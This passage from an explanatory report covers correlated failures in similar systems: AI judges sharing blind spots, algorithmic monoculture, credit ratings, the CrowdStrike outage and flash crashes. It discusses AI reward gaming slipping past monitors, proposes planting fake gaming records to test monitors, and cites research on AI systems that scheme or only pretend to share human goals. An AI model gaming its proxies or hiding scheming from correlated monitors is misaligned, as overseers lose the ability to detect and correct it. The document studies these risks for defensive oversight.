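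Searching old records thoroughly, as Anthropic did, reduces the problem but can find only gaming that the search method can detect. A company could learn more by planting gaming itself, much as Roth and colleagues planted exploits in their games. For example, it could secretly add realistic records of gaming to its logs, then measure how long its monitors and staff take to find each one and how many they never find.

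## Whether similar systems reveal or hide each other's failures

One update can fix a flaw that fifty lenders share, but only after someone discovers it, and similarity can make that less likely. If only one lender offered loans with low early payments, its accounts would look odd beside everyone else's, but they wouldn't stand out if all fifty offered the same loans.

AI checkers can have the same problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical fraud-detection system with five AI agents built from one language model. Fraudsters discover a pattern of wording that the model misreads, and all five agents miss the fraud. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence, and the fraud continues until human auditors spot the pattern. How realistic this scenario is depends on how often different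 models make the same mistakes.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

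Even unrelated models would probably choose the same wrong answers more often than by chance, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But that doesn't easily explain why some pairs agree so much more than others. One model from Google and another from the software company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

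Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure, which counts only agreement beyond chance:

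similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 81 percent of the questions. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is about 0.46, where 0 is what independent models would score and 1 is complete agreement. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.)

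Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and its cause is still unclear.

Models therefore seem to become more similar as they become more capable, and using several providers removes little of that similarity. Most of the models in these two studies are now outdated, but tests of newer models as judges, described below, produced similar results.

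A better approach may be to measure how differently models behave, regardless of who built them. For *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models, then used file compression to compare the models' writing. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together than two that share few. Tieman and Markou subtracted the part of the difference that came only from which characters the models used, leaving differences in the order of those characters.

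The study compared the results with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Because some wrong answers are tempting to many models, it estimated chance agreement on each question from the other models in the study. The pairs with the most different writing patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167). Differences in meaning were almost useless for predicting this agreement (0.139 compared with 0.141).

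The relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for capability and meaning, but it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team of models chosen this way would catch more errors.

### Judges with the same blind spots

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. The judge may mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they disagreed.

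Goel and colleagues tested nine AI models as judges of other models' answers, without giving them the correct answers. One judge, Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model, rated a small model from its own family as right 71 percent of the time and a larger model from Meta as right 67 percent of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model had scored 41 percent and Meta's model 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy.

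An obvious remedy is to use several judges, but correlated errors make a panel less informative than it looks. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

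With a correlation that high, two judges that each miss 10 percent of gaming cases would miss the same case about 6 percent of the time, instead of the 1 percent expected if their errors were independent.

Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three of Google's Gemini models did. Mixing strong and weak models did reduce the overlap. The average correlation between a leading model's errors and those of a weaker open-weight model was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

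More independence did not always mean better decisions. In the first test, the three leading models on their own were right 93 percent of the time, and the mixed panel of eleven was right 92 percent of the time. In a test about the safety of answers, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71 percent to their 68. Weaker judges are probably most useful on questions that strong judges often get wrong.

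Even unanimous panels of models can be wrong surprisingly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

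Panels of people had roughly twice as many effective votes as the models. But Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. A mistake that most people make would therefore count as correct, so the comparison probably makes people look more independent than they are.

A low measured correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness shared by only some judges by changing the correct answers for examples that judges with a similar bias would get wrong. When they changed a fifth of the answers, only 79 percent of the panel's most confident decisions were right. Yet the measured correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared more independent. To catch this kind of failure, a company needs some examples whose answers it established without the judges.

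### Safety evidence that fails together

The same problem could affect the evidence that an AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to judge whether the next AI system is safe. It argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

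Ten papers might each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the system is scheming, and each paper halves the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the chance to about 0.1 percent. But suppose that, after reading all ten, people still see a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 5 percent, fifty times as high, and ninety more papers based on the same theory would barely lower it.

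Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents because they may share weights, training data and training methods, and because they can produce far more papers than people can compare. This is an argument about future research, and they do not measure the size of the effect. One of their suggestions is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check carefully. Having an agent choose a few key existing papers would be simpler, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

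Dung and Mai ask a similar question about safeguards. They consider seven techniques for making AI safe and seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a system that only pretends to share human goals. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers are three of the cheapest techniques, and they share almost all their weaknesses.

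Two other techniques complement each other better. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The other technique changes patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. Together they might cover almost all of the seven conditions, but both could fail if a system behaves well in training and differently elsewhere. Nobody knows yet whether they would work well together in practice. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. They also examine which weaknesses the techniques share, and two techniques with the same weakness won't necessarily fail on the same occasion.

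### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a crop that a single disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that it can do harm even without a shock comparable to a disease. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each can use its own recruiters or buy a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. Buying the algorithm can be each firm's best choice whatever the other does, yet leave both worse off than if neither had bought it.

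In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is excellent. A hiring algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 65 percent of the time, and each firm's recruiters do so 55 percent of the time. When either method fails to rank that candidate first, second and last place are equally likely. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, and the excellent one is among them 82.5 percent of the time. If both firms use their own recruiters, the second firm judges the remaining candidates independently after the first makes a mistake, and one of the firms hires the excellent candidate about 85 percent of the time.

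Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiters if the other keeps the algorithm. Switching alone would cut its chance of getting the excellent candidate from 41 to 39 percent, even though each firm would have a 42 percent chance if both switched. Each firm can also see that the algorithm is more accurate than its recruiters, so neither notices a problem.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that, in this kind of model, firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least about half of the best possible total. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a single algorithm could combine all the information separate algorithms would have used, and so match or beat them. In the example, a vendor could give both firms a ranking that averages many independent opinions. This would prevent the loss of information, but a fault in the vendor's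 software would still affect both firms.

Kim and colleagues tested some of these ideas with language models that rated real résumés. They simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have gotten no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

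In a fuller simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, the firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each of several developers. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale on a monoculture in finance, where "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". The ratings of mortgage securities are probably the best-known example.

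A credit rating is a proxy for how likely a bond's issuer is to pay what it owes. Before 2008, the rating agencies Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch rated most bonds backed by US mortgages. The banks that created the bonds paid for the ratings, and many investors could hold only highly rated bonds.

Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold the income from them in slices. The lowest slice took the first losses, so the top slice lost money only if many borrowers defaulted. Its safety therefore depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. In a pool of just two loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default, the top slice might lose money only if both default. That happens 1.9 percent of the time if the correlation between defaults is 0.1, and 5.5 percent of the time if it is 0.5. A rating agency that assumed a correlation of 0.1 when it was really 0.5 would make the slice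 look almost three times as safe as it was.

Banks could run a planned pool through versions of the rating agencies' models and adjust it until as much of it as possible qualified for triple-A, the top rating. If one agency was too strict, they could go to another. This was gaming even where nobody lied, because it selected pools whose risks the models underestimated.

The rating agencies used similar data and gave little weight to the possibility that house prices would fall sharply nationwide. A bond often had ratings from two agencies, but the second rating was therefore less independent than it looked. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's had no model designed for subprime mortgages until late 2006, when it had already rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

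While house prices rose, borrowers in trouble could usually sell or refinance, so the shared error caused few losses. Prices peaked in 2006, and in July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities in one day. The Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating. Banks and funds in many countries held similar bonds, so they took losses at the same time, and few healthy buyers were left.

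If only one agency had made this error, its ratings would have differed from the others', and investors might have asked why. But the banks might also have taken all their business to that agency. Competition for customers may have been one reason the agencies were so alike.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that has deep access to the computers it protects. It frequently sends small updates to help the software recognize new attacks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent one to customers' Windows computers around the world. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of information when it had only 20, and the computers crashed.

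This was an ordinary software fault, not proxy gaming. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The affected devices included computers at hospitals, banks and airlines, and Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights.

CrowdStrike found the cause quickly and withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The cause was easier to identify because there was only one, and because the many computers without the software still worked. But crashed computers often could not receive the correction, so someone had to restart each of these and delete the faulty file by hand. Six days later, about 97 percent of the affected computers were running again.

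CrowdStrike had introduced the underlying flaw, the mismatch between 20 and 21 pieces of information, in February, before the update. Several updates in March and April did no harm because none of them used the 21st piece. The program that checked updates before release was also written as if all 21 would be available, so it failed on the same point as the software it was protecting, much as a panel of similar AI judges can fail together.

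In both cases, similarity made the collapse more severe, because the same failure reached many organizations at once and left fewer healthy ones to help. Its effect on the lag depended on the trigger. The rating models' shared assumption could stay hidden as long as house prices rose everywhere, and bad bonds kept accumulating in the meantime. CrowdStrike's flaw also stayed hidden until something triggered it, but no damage accumulated during those months. After the trigger, the computers' similarity made the failure obvious, because millions of them showed the same blue error screen.

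CrowdStrike later began to release such updates in stages. If the July update had first gone to 1 percent of the computers it crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company could have stopped there. A staged release makes similarity useful, because what happens to the first group predicts what will happen to the rest. But it works only if the harm appears before the next group receives the update. If the fifty lenders tested their shared model at one bank for a year, they would see that 97 percent of its new loans were up to date, and they would probably introduce it everywhere before the harm appeared.

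## Flash crashes and tight coupling

Automated financial markets usually move too fast for a staged release. One firm's trade changes the prices that other firms' software monitors, and the fastest software reacts in millionths or even billionths of a second (Min and Borch, 2022, *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*). Exchanges also record every trade, so researchers can reconstruct market failures in unusual detail.

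### Coupling and complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because they are both tightly coupled and interactively complex. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects other parts, with little slack to absorb it. In an interactively complex system, separate small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot at first understand.

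People can usually cope with a system that has only one of these properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a new timetable has strange effects, the staff have weeks to work out why. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can decide in advance which gates to open in a flood. In a system with both properties, the operators have neither the time to understand a failure nor a plan that fits it. They also can't safely test a fix, because the situation changes before the result is clear.

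According to Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's work, four things went wrong within 13 seconds at Three Mile Island. The operators checked that the emergency pumps were running, but nobody discovered for eight minutes that closed valves were blocking the water. A relief valve stuck open and leaked coolant for 140 minutes. A light on the control panel indicated that this valve was closed, but the light was in effect a proxy for the valve's position, since it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

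The review also describes a conflict over who should control such a system. Operators need to act promptly on their own judgment because the system is complex. But tight coupling means that one operator's action immediately changes the problem another is trying to solve, which requires central control.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider Perrow too pessimistic. They agree with him that backup systems add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, also recommends building systems from modules, so that a failure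 in one does not spread to the rest. The remaining disagreement is largely about how often people will give up speed and efficiency to get this slack.

### Thirty-six minutes on May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The Flash Crash, as it became known, began in the E-mini, a futures contract investors use to bet on the S&P 500 stock index or protect themselves against a fall in it. Investors were already nervous because of bad economic news from Europe.

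The staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account that autumn. A mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall in price. Its software was set to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The whole sale took about twenty minutes. In a similar sale the company had made earlier, using methods that also took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

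| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The software starts selling |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose software trades very rapidly and rarely holds a position for long, buy about 3,300 more contracts than they sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | They sell about 2,000 of these, and the price falls by about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
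| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The software finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

The selling spread to the stock market because some traders bought cheap E-minis and immediately sold the matching shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, with some shares selling for a penny.

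The seller's software used trading volume as a proxy for liquidity, meaning how much someone can sell without moving the price far. The two usually rise together because many trades mean many willing buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised volume. The software responded by selling more, and its sales raised volume further. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this loop as the core of the official explanation.

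A simple calculation shows how strong the loop could be. Suppose other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and the software sells 9 percent of the previous minute's total volume. If each contract it sells changes hands only once, its sales settle at about 990 a minute. If fast traders resell each contract so that it changes hands six times, sales settle at about 1,960 a minute, even though no more people want to own the contracts. If each contract changes hands twelve times, volume and sales grow without limit.

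This case differs from an AI system that learns to inflate its score, because nobody was trying to raise the volume. But the failures are related, because using the proxy changed what it measured. The exchange also published a better measure, the number of buy orders waiting at the ten price levels nearest the last trade. Across the whole market, such orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. Even a rule that slowed the sale when the price dropped would probably have helped.

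In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts over four days. They classified the 16 most active middlemen as high-frequency traders. This group never held a net position larger than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never exceeded 1,500. The sale was therefore more than twelve times the most that both groups together were willing to hold. The amount they were willing to hold was the market's buffer, and it was no larger on May 6 even though trading volume was more than double the average of the previous three days.

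The high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in much the same way during the fall as on the three days before, while the market makers' pattern changed. The crash would therefore have been hard to predict by testing each fast trader's software under normal conditions. The danger came from the interaction between a large sale and many programs that were all working as usual.

### Disputes over the cause

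In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, Waddell & Reed disputed the official account, saying that its trades made up only about 1 percent of the day's 5.7 million contracts and that the market normally absorbs sales of that size easily. But this defense relies on trading volume, the same proxy the software used. Fast traders were trading so much with one another that a sale could be a tiny share of the volume and still far exceed what those traders were willing to hold.

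The company's other argument, that the price also rose while it was selling, is stronger. The software had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 or so during the recovery. A sale of this size was therefore not enough by itself to make prices collapse, and it also mattered whether buyers were present. Several traders likewise told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the sale was not the cause.

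Kirilenko and colleagues found that during the fall, investors building large short positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than those building long positions bought. The mutual fund company's software sold close to that number in the same period, which supports the view that the sale was important. An earlier version of the study, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded.

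One rival explanation is deliberate gaming. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Trading software uses waiting orders as a proxy for supply and demand, so fake sell orders can push the price down. However, Sarao had switched off his order-placing program shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and many researchers doubt that he did much to cause it.

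Other researchers looked at the connections between markets. Delays in the New York Stock Exchange's computers made its prices look unreliable, so many firms' software stopped trading as a precaution. Orders rerouted to Nasdaq then overwhelmed its systems. CFA Institute's *Signal Failure* (2013) describes a more general danger, that a computer glitch in one market can make investors sell in another because they watch the liquidity of related assets for warnings about their own. In his statement on the official report, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton 2010, *Crash Cart*).

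The crash was obvious within minutes, but regulators took almost five months to publish a detailed explanation, and people were still disputing it years later. A very fast failure can therefore take a long time to understand even when it is easy to detect. The SEC approved new trading pauses for individual stocks by mid-June, before it had a full explanation.

### Slow build-up, sudden collapse

A collapse that takes minutes has not necessarily come early. Some of the fastest market failures followed years of build-up.

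#### October 1987

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent. One suspected cause was portfolio insurance, a strategy in which investors follow a computer model, selling stock-index futures as the market falls and buying them back as it rises. This can limit one investor's losses if others are willing to buy. Two finance professors, Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, began selling portfolio insurance in the early 1980s, and by 1987 it covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares.

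The market had already dropped sharply over the previous three days. A presidential commission estimated that, by Friday evening, investors following the models should have sold at least $12 billion but had sold less than $4 billion. That left much of the selling for Monday, and other traders could anticipate it.

The economist Sanford Grossman explained how such plans could stay hidden. Investors who want protection can also buy put options, which give them the right to sell at a fixed price. If many investors buy these options, the price of the options rises, and everyone can see the demand for protection. Portfolio insurance replaced these purchases with instructions inside separate computers, so nobody could tell from prices how many investors planned to sell when the market fell.

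Portfolio insurance can't fully explain the crash. The economist Richard Roll found that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20 percent that month, and that the US market did better than most. Many of the other countries had little or no computerized trading. The strategy may have made Monday worse in New York without being the main reason prices fell.

#### August 2007

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied a less visible collapse, which mainly affected funds that use statistical models to buy some stocks and bet against others. Many of these funds lost heavily from August 7 to 9, 2007. The S&P 500 rose on the first two of those days, so the losses didn't show in the main index.

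Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which buys stocks that have recently done badly and bets against those that have done well. Its average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, as more money went into similar strategies. Funds borrowed more to keep up their returns. Khandani and Lo hypothesize that one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgage securities, and that its sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then had to sell too.

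The simulated strategy, run with heavy borrowing, lost 4.6, 11.3 and 11.4 percent on the three days, then gained 23.7 percent on the fourth. A fund that could hold on throughout would have ended about 7 percent down. One forced to sell everything on the third evening would have missed the rebound and lost about 25 percent.

These funds were tightly coupled because they held the same stocks. When one fund sold, the value of another's holdings fell immediately, even if neither had lent to the other or knew the other existed. Similarity between systems can create coupling as well as shared mistakes.

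#### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC, Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Because of a change made in 2005, that function no longer stopped once it had bought or sold enough. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on, so the eighth server started running the old function and kept sending orders.

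Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to make the same mistake as the eighth. This fits Perrow's theory closely, because the engineers had to act before they understood the problem and their first repair made it worse.

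Knight's mistake was a software fault at one firm, not proxy gaming or a collapse of many similar systems. As Min and Borch note, the SEC said the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A human trader making the same mistake could not have placed millions of orders before someone noticed.

#### Crashes too fast to see

Much smaller collapses are common. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched US stock prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for cases where a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day.

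The thousands of small failures did not give people the warnings that the hopeful view predicts, because each ended before a person could react, and Johnson and colleagues counted them only after the crash of 2010. People can learn from small failures only if someone monitors the system at the time scale on which the failures happen.

It is also unclear what people could have learned from these events. Johnson and colleagues saw signs that market behavior changes at speeds too fast for people to take part. Anton Golub and colleagues attributed such crashes mainly to trading being split among many exchanges and to a type of order that sweeps through several of them at once. If they are right, many of the crashes may have come from single large orders, with no chain reaction between machines.

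| Episode | What built up | Build-up | Collapse | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Portfolio insurance on $60–90 billion of shares | Several years | One day, after three days of smaller falls | About two years to regain the August 1987 peak |
| August 2007 | Similar bets with borrowed money | About a decade | Three days | One day for most of the simulated loss |
| May 2010 | High-frequency traders' holdings of 3,300 contracts | Nine minutes | About four and a half minutes | About 23 minutes |
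| Knight Capital, 2012 | A flaw in unused code | Seven years | 45 minutes | None, and a competitor soon bought the firm |

The short build-up in 2010 was only the fast traders' accumulation of contracts. The market had taken years to become dependent on traders who hold such small positions. Apart from that case, fast machines shortened the collapse much more than the build-up. The build-up depended on how quickly investors adopted a strategy, as when pension funds signed up for portfolio insurance, or on how long a flaw went without a trigger.

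### When connections absorb a shock and when they spread it

Two models help explain why closely connected systems can go a long time without a large failure and then have a very large one.

*Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) models banks that lend to one another. Suppose loans to other banks make up 20 percent of a bank's assets, and its capital can absorb losses of 4 percent of its assets. If it has lent equally to four banks and one fails without repaying anything, the lender loses 5 percent and fails too. If it has lent equally to ten, each loan is worth 2 percent, so it can survive one such failure but not three.

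When banks have very few connections, adding more makes contagion more likely because it gives failures a way to spread. Beyond a certain point, more connections make contagion rarer because each bank has spread its loans widely enough to survive the failure of one borrower. But if several banks do fail, almost every other bank has lent to some of them. In simulations where banks averaged more than about eight connections, contagion broke out in at most 5 of 1,000 runs, but every bank failed whenever it did.

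Gai and Kapadia conclude that a financial system's survival of past large shocks is a poor guide to whether it will survive the next one, partly because the effect of a shock depends on where it hits. Suppose the fifty lenders had lent to one another and survived nine bankruptcies without contagion. A tenth could still bring them all down if it hit several borrowers of the same lenders at once. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2011) reach a similar result with a different model, in which dense connections stabilize a financial system against small shocks but spread large ones.

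*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies two networks with a model based on piles of sand. The grains stand for any kind of load, such as electricity demand on a power grid. Each point in a network can hold a limited number of grains. Grains fall on points at random, and an overloaded point passes its grains to its neighbors, which may then overflow too. Most of these cascades are small, but a few cover almost the whole network.

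When about 7.5 percent of the points had a link to the other network, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network was 70 percent lower than when the two networks had almost no links between them, because the other network absorbed some of the load. The chance rose again as more links were added, because each link also lets the other network send load back and increases the total load the system can hold, which feeds larger cascades.

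Adding links between two networks can reduce the large cascades within each network but make the largest cascades across both bigger. If the networks differ in load or capacity, at most one of them can have the number of links that is best for it. In the model, having no links minimizes a network's small cascades but makes its large ones more common, much as preventing small blackouts could make large ones more frequent in the simulated power grid.

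Both models imply that a lack of recent failures is weak evidence of safety in a closely connected system. They don't show that AI systems with the same flaw will fail in this way. In both models a failure spreads through links, but fifty lenders that rent one AI model can make the same mistake without being linked. Gai and Kapadia's model partly covers this case, because a failing bank's sales reduce the price of assets that other banks also hold. Neither model includes a proxy, so neither can show how long gaming stays hidden before the first failure.

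### Pausing trading

A circuit breaker automatically pauses or restricts trading when prices move too far. US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. The pause in the E-mini on May 6 came from a more specialized safeguard. The exchange's computer checked whether waiting sell orders, which take effect when the price falls to a set level, would move the price by more than six index points, or about half a percent. If so, it stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarted with an auction.

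The price stopped falling when the pause ended, which is the best-known evidence that such pauses work. The pause could plausibly have caused this, since five seconds gave buyers' software ample time to respond before any more sales took place. But this is only one case, and the price might have stopped falling without the pause.

Min and Borch, however, report that halts on the New York Stock Exchange the same afternoon did nothing to calm the market. Many trading firms also had their own emergency stops. Stopping protected each firm, but together the stops removed buyers when they were most needed. Min and Borch conclude that careful risk management within firms can sometimes make the whole market less stable, so regulators also need to consider how the firms' safeguards interact.

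Individual pauses caused a similar problem on August 24, 2015, when US exchanges halted trading in particular stocks and funds almost 1,300 times. Pausing one part of a complex system can remove information that another part needs. In this case, traders found it hard to value funds that held hundreds of stocks while some of those stocks were not trading. The prices of several funds fell much further than the value of their holdings.

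Traders may also sell sooner if they expect a pause to prevent them from selling later. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed them for the day after a 7 percent fall. On the fourth day of trading under the rule, the markets closed within about half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. Many people blamed the closure on traders rushing to sell before a halt, although prices were also falling for other reasons and the two thresholds were very close together.

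The American market-wide rule worked more smoothly in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell by 7 percent on four days that month, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index never reached the next threshold, 13 percent. But on some of those days it fell further after the pause, probably because the bad news about Covid-19 was real. A pause helps most when buyers exist but need time to arrive, and it can't restore value that has actually been lost.

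### What markets have that other systems lack

Flash crashes are strong evidence that a proxy can fail faster than people can respond, and that systems working as designed can fail together. They are much weaker evidence that such failures are usually recoverable, because markets have three advantages that many other systems lack.

The first is an underlying value for prices to return to. At 2:45 on May 6, the companies in the S&P 500 had the same products and roughly the same prospects as an hour before. Anyone who recognized this could profit by buying, and their purchases helped push prices back up. After trawlers had caught most of the northern cod, by contrast, nobody could profit by quickly restoring the stock, and the commercial fishery reopened only in 2024, with a small quota.

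Exchanges can also cancel trades. After the Flash Crash, they cancelled trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below their earlier level, including sales at a penny. After Knight Capital's mistake, however, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved the most, and Knight bore the losses on the rest. Outside markets, people can often restore an earlier version of an AI system, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but they can't undo the decisions that users made on the withdrawn version's advice.

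The third advantage is that trading can stop briefly without much damage, whereas a hospital that depends on an AI system to monitor its patients may not be able to switch it off for 15 minutes.

The 2010 recovery was also fast because the harm appeared quickly. Every trader could see the E-mini's price falling, so trading could stop before much more damage built up. The lender's losses, by contrast, stay hidden for thirty months.

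A circuit breaker also needs a measurement that changes when something goes wrong. The exchange's safeguard tracked prices and waiting orders, which changed as the trouble happened. A similar safeguard based on the lender's first-year success would never stop a loan, because that figure would not fall before the bankruptcy.

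## Simulated markets run by AI agents

In a simulated market, researchers can change the speed of the software or the variety of traders and compare the results, which they can't do with a real event like the Flash Crash. They also set each asset's true value, so they can measure exactly how far its price is from that value. Several recent studies have filled such markets with AI agents, and their findings differ on how alike the agents are and how much this matters.

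### Good and bad information

Suppose a share is worth $120 but trades at $100. A trader who knows this buys, which pushes the price towards the true value. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, call this the corrective part of a trader's behavior. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as following a recent trend or reacting to the tone of an analyst's report. When traders differ, these other reactions mostly cancel out. When traders are alike, the reactions add up. The variance of the average non-corrective action among N traders is

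(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for a single trader and ρ is the average correlation between two traders. The first term shrinks as more traders join. The second does not depend on N, so it sets a floor that no number of extra traders can lower.

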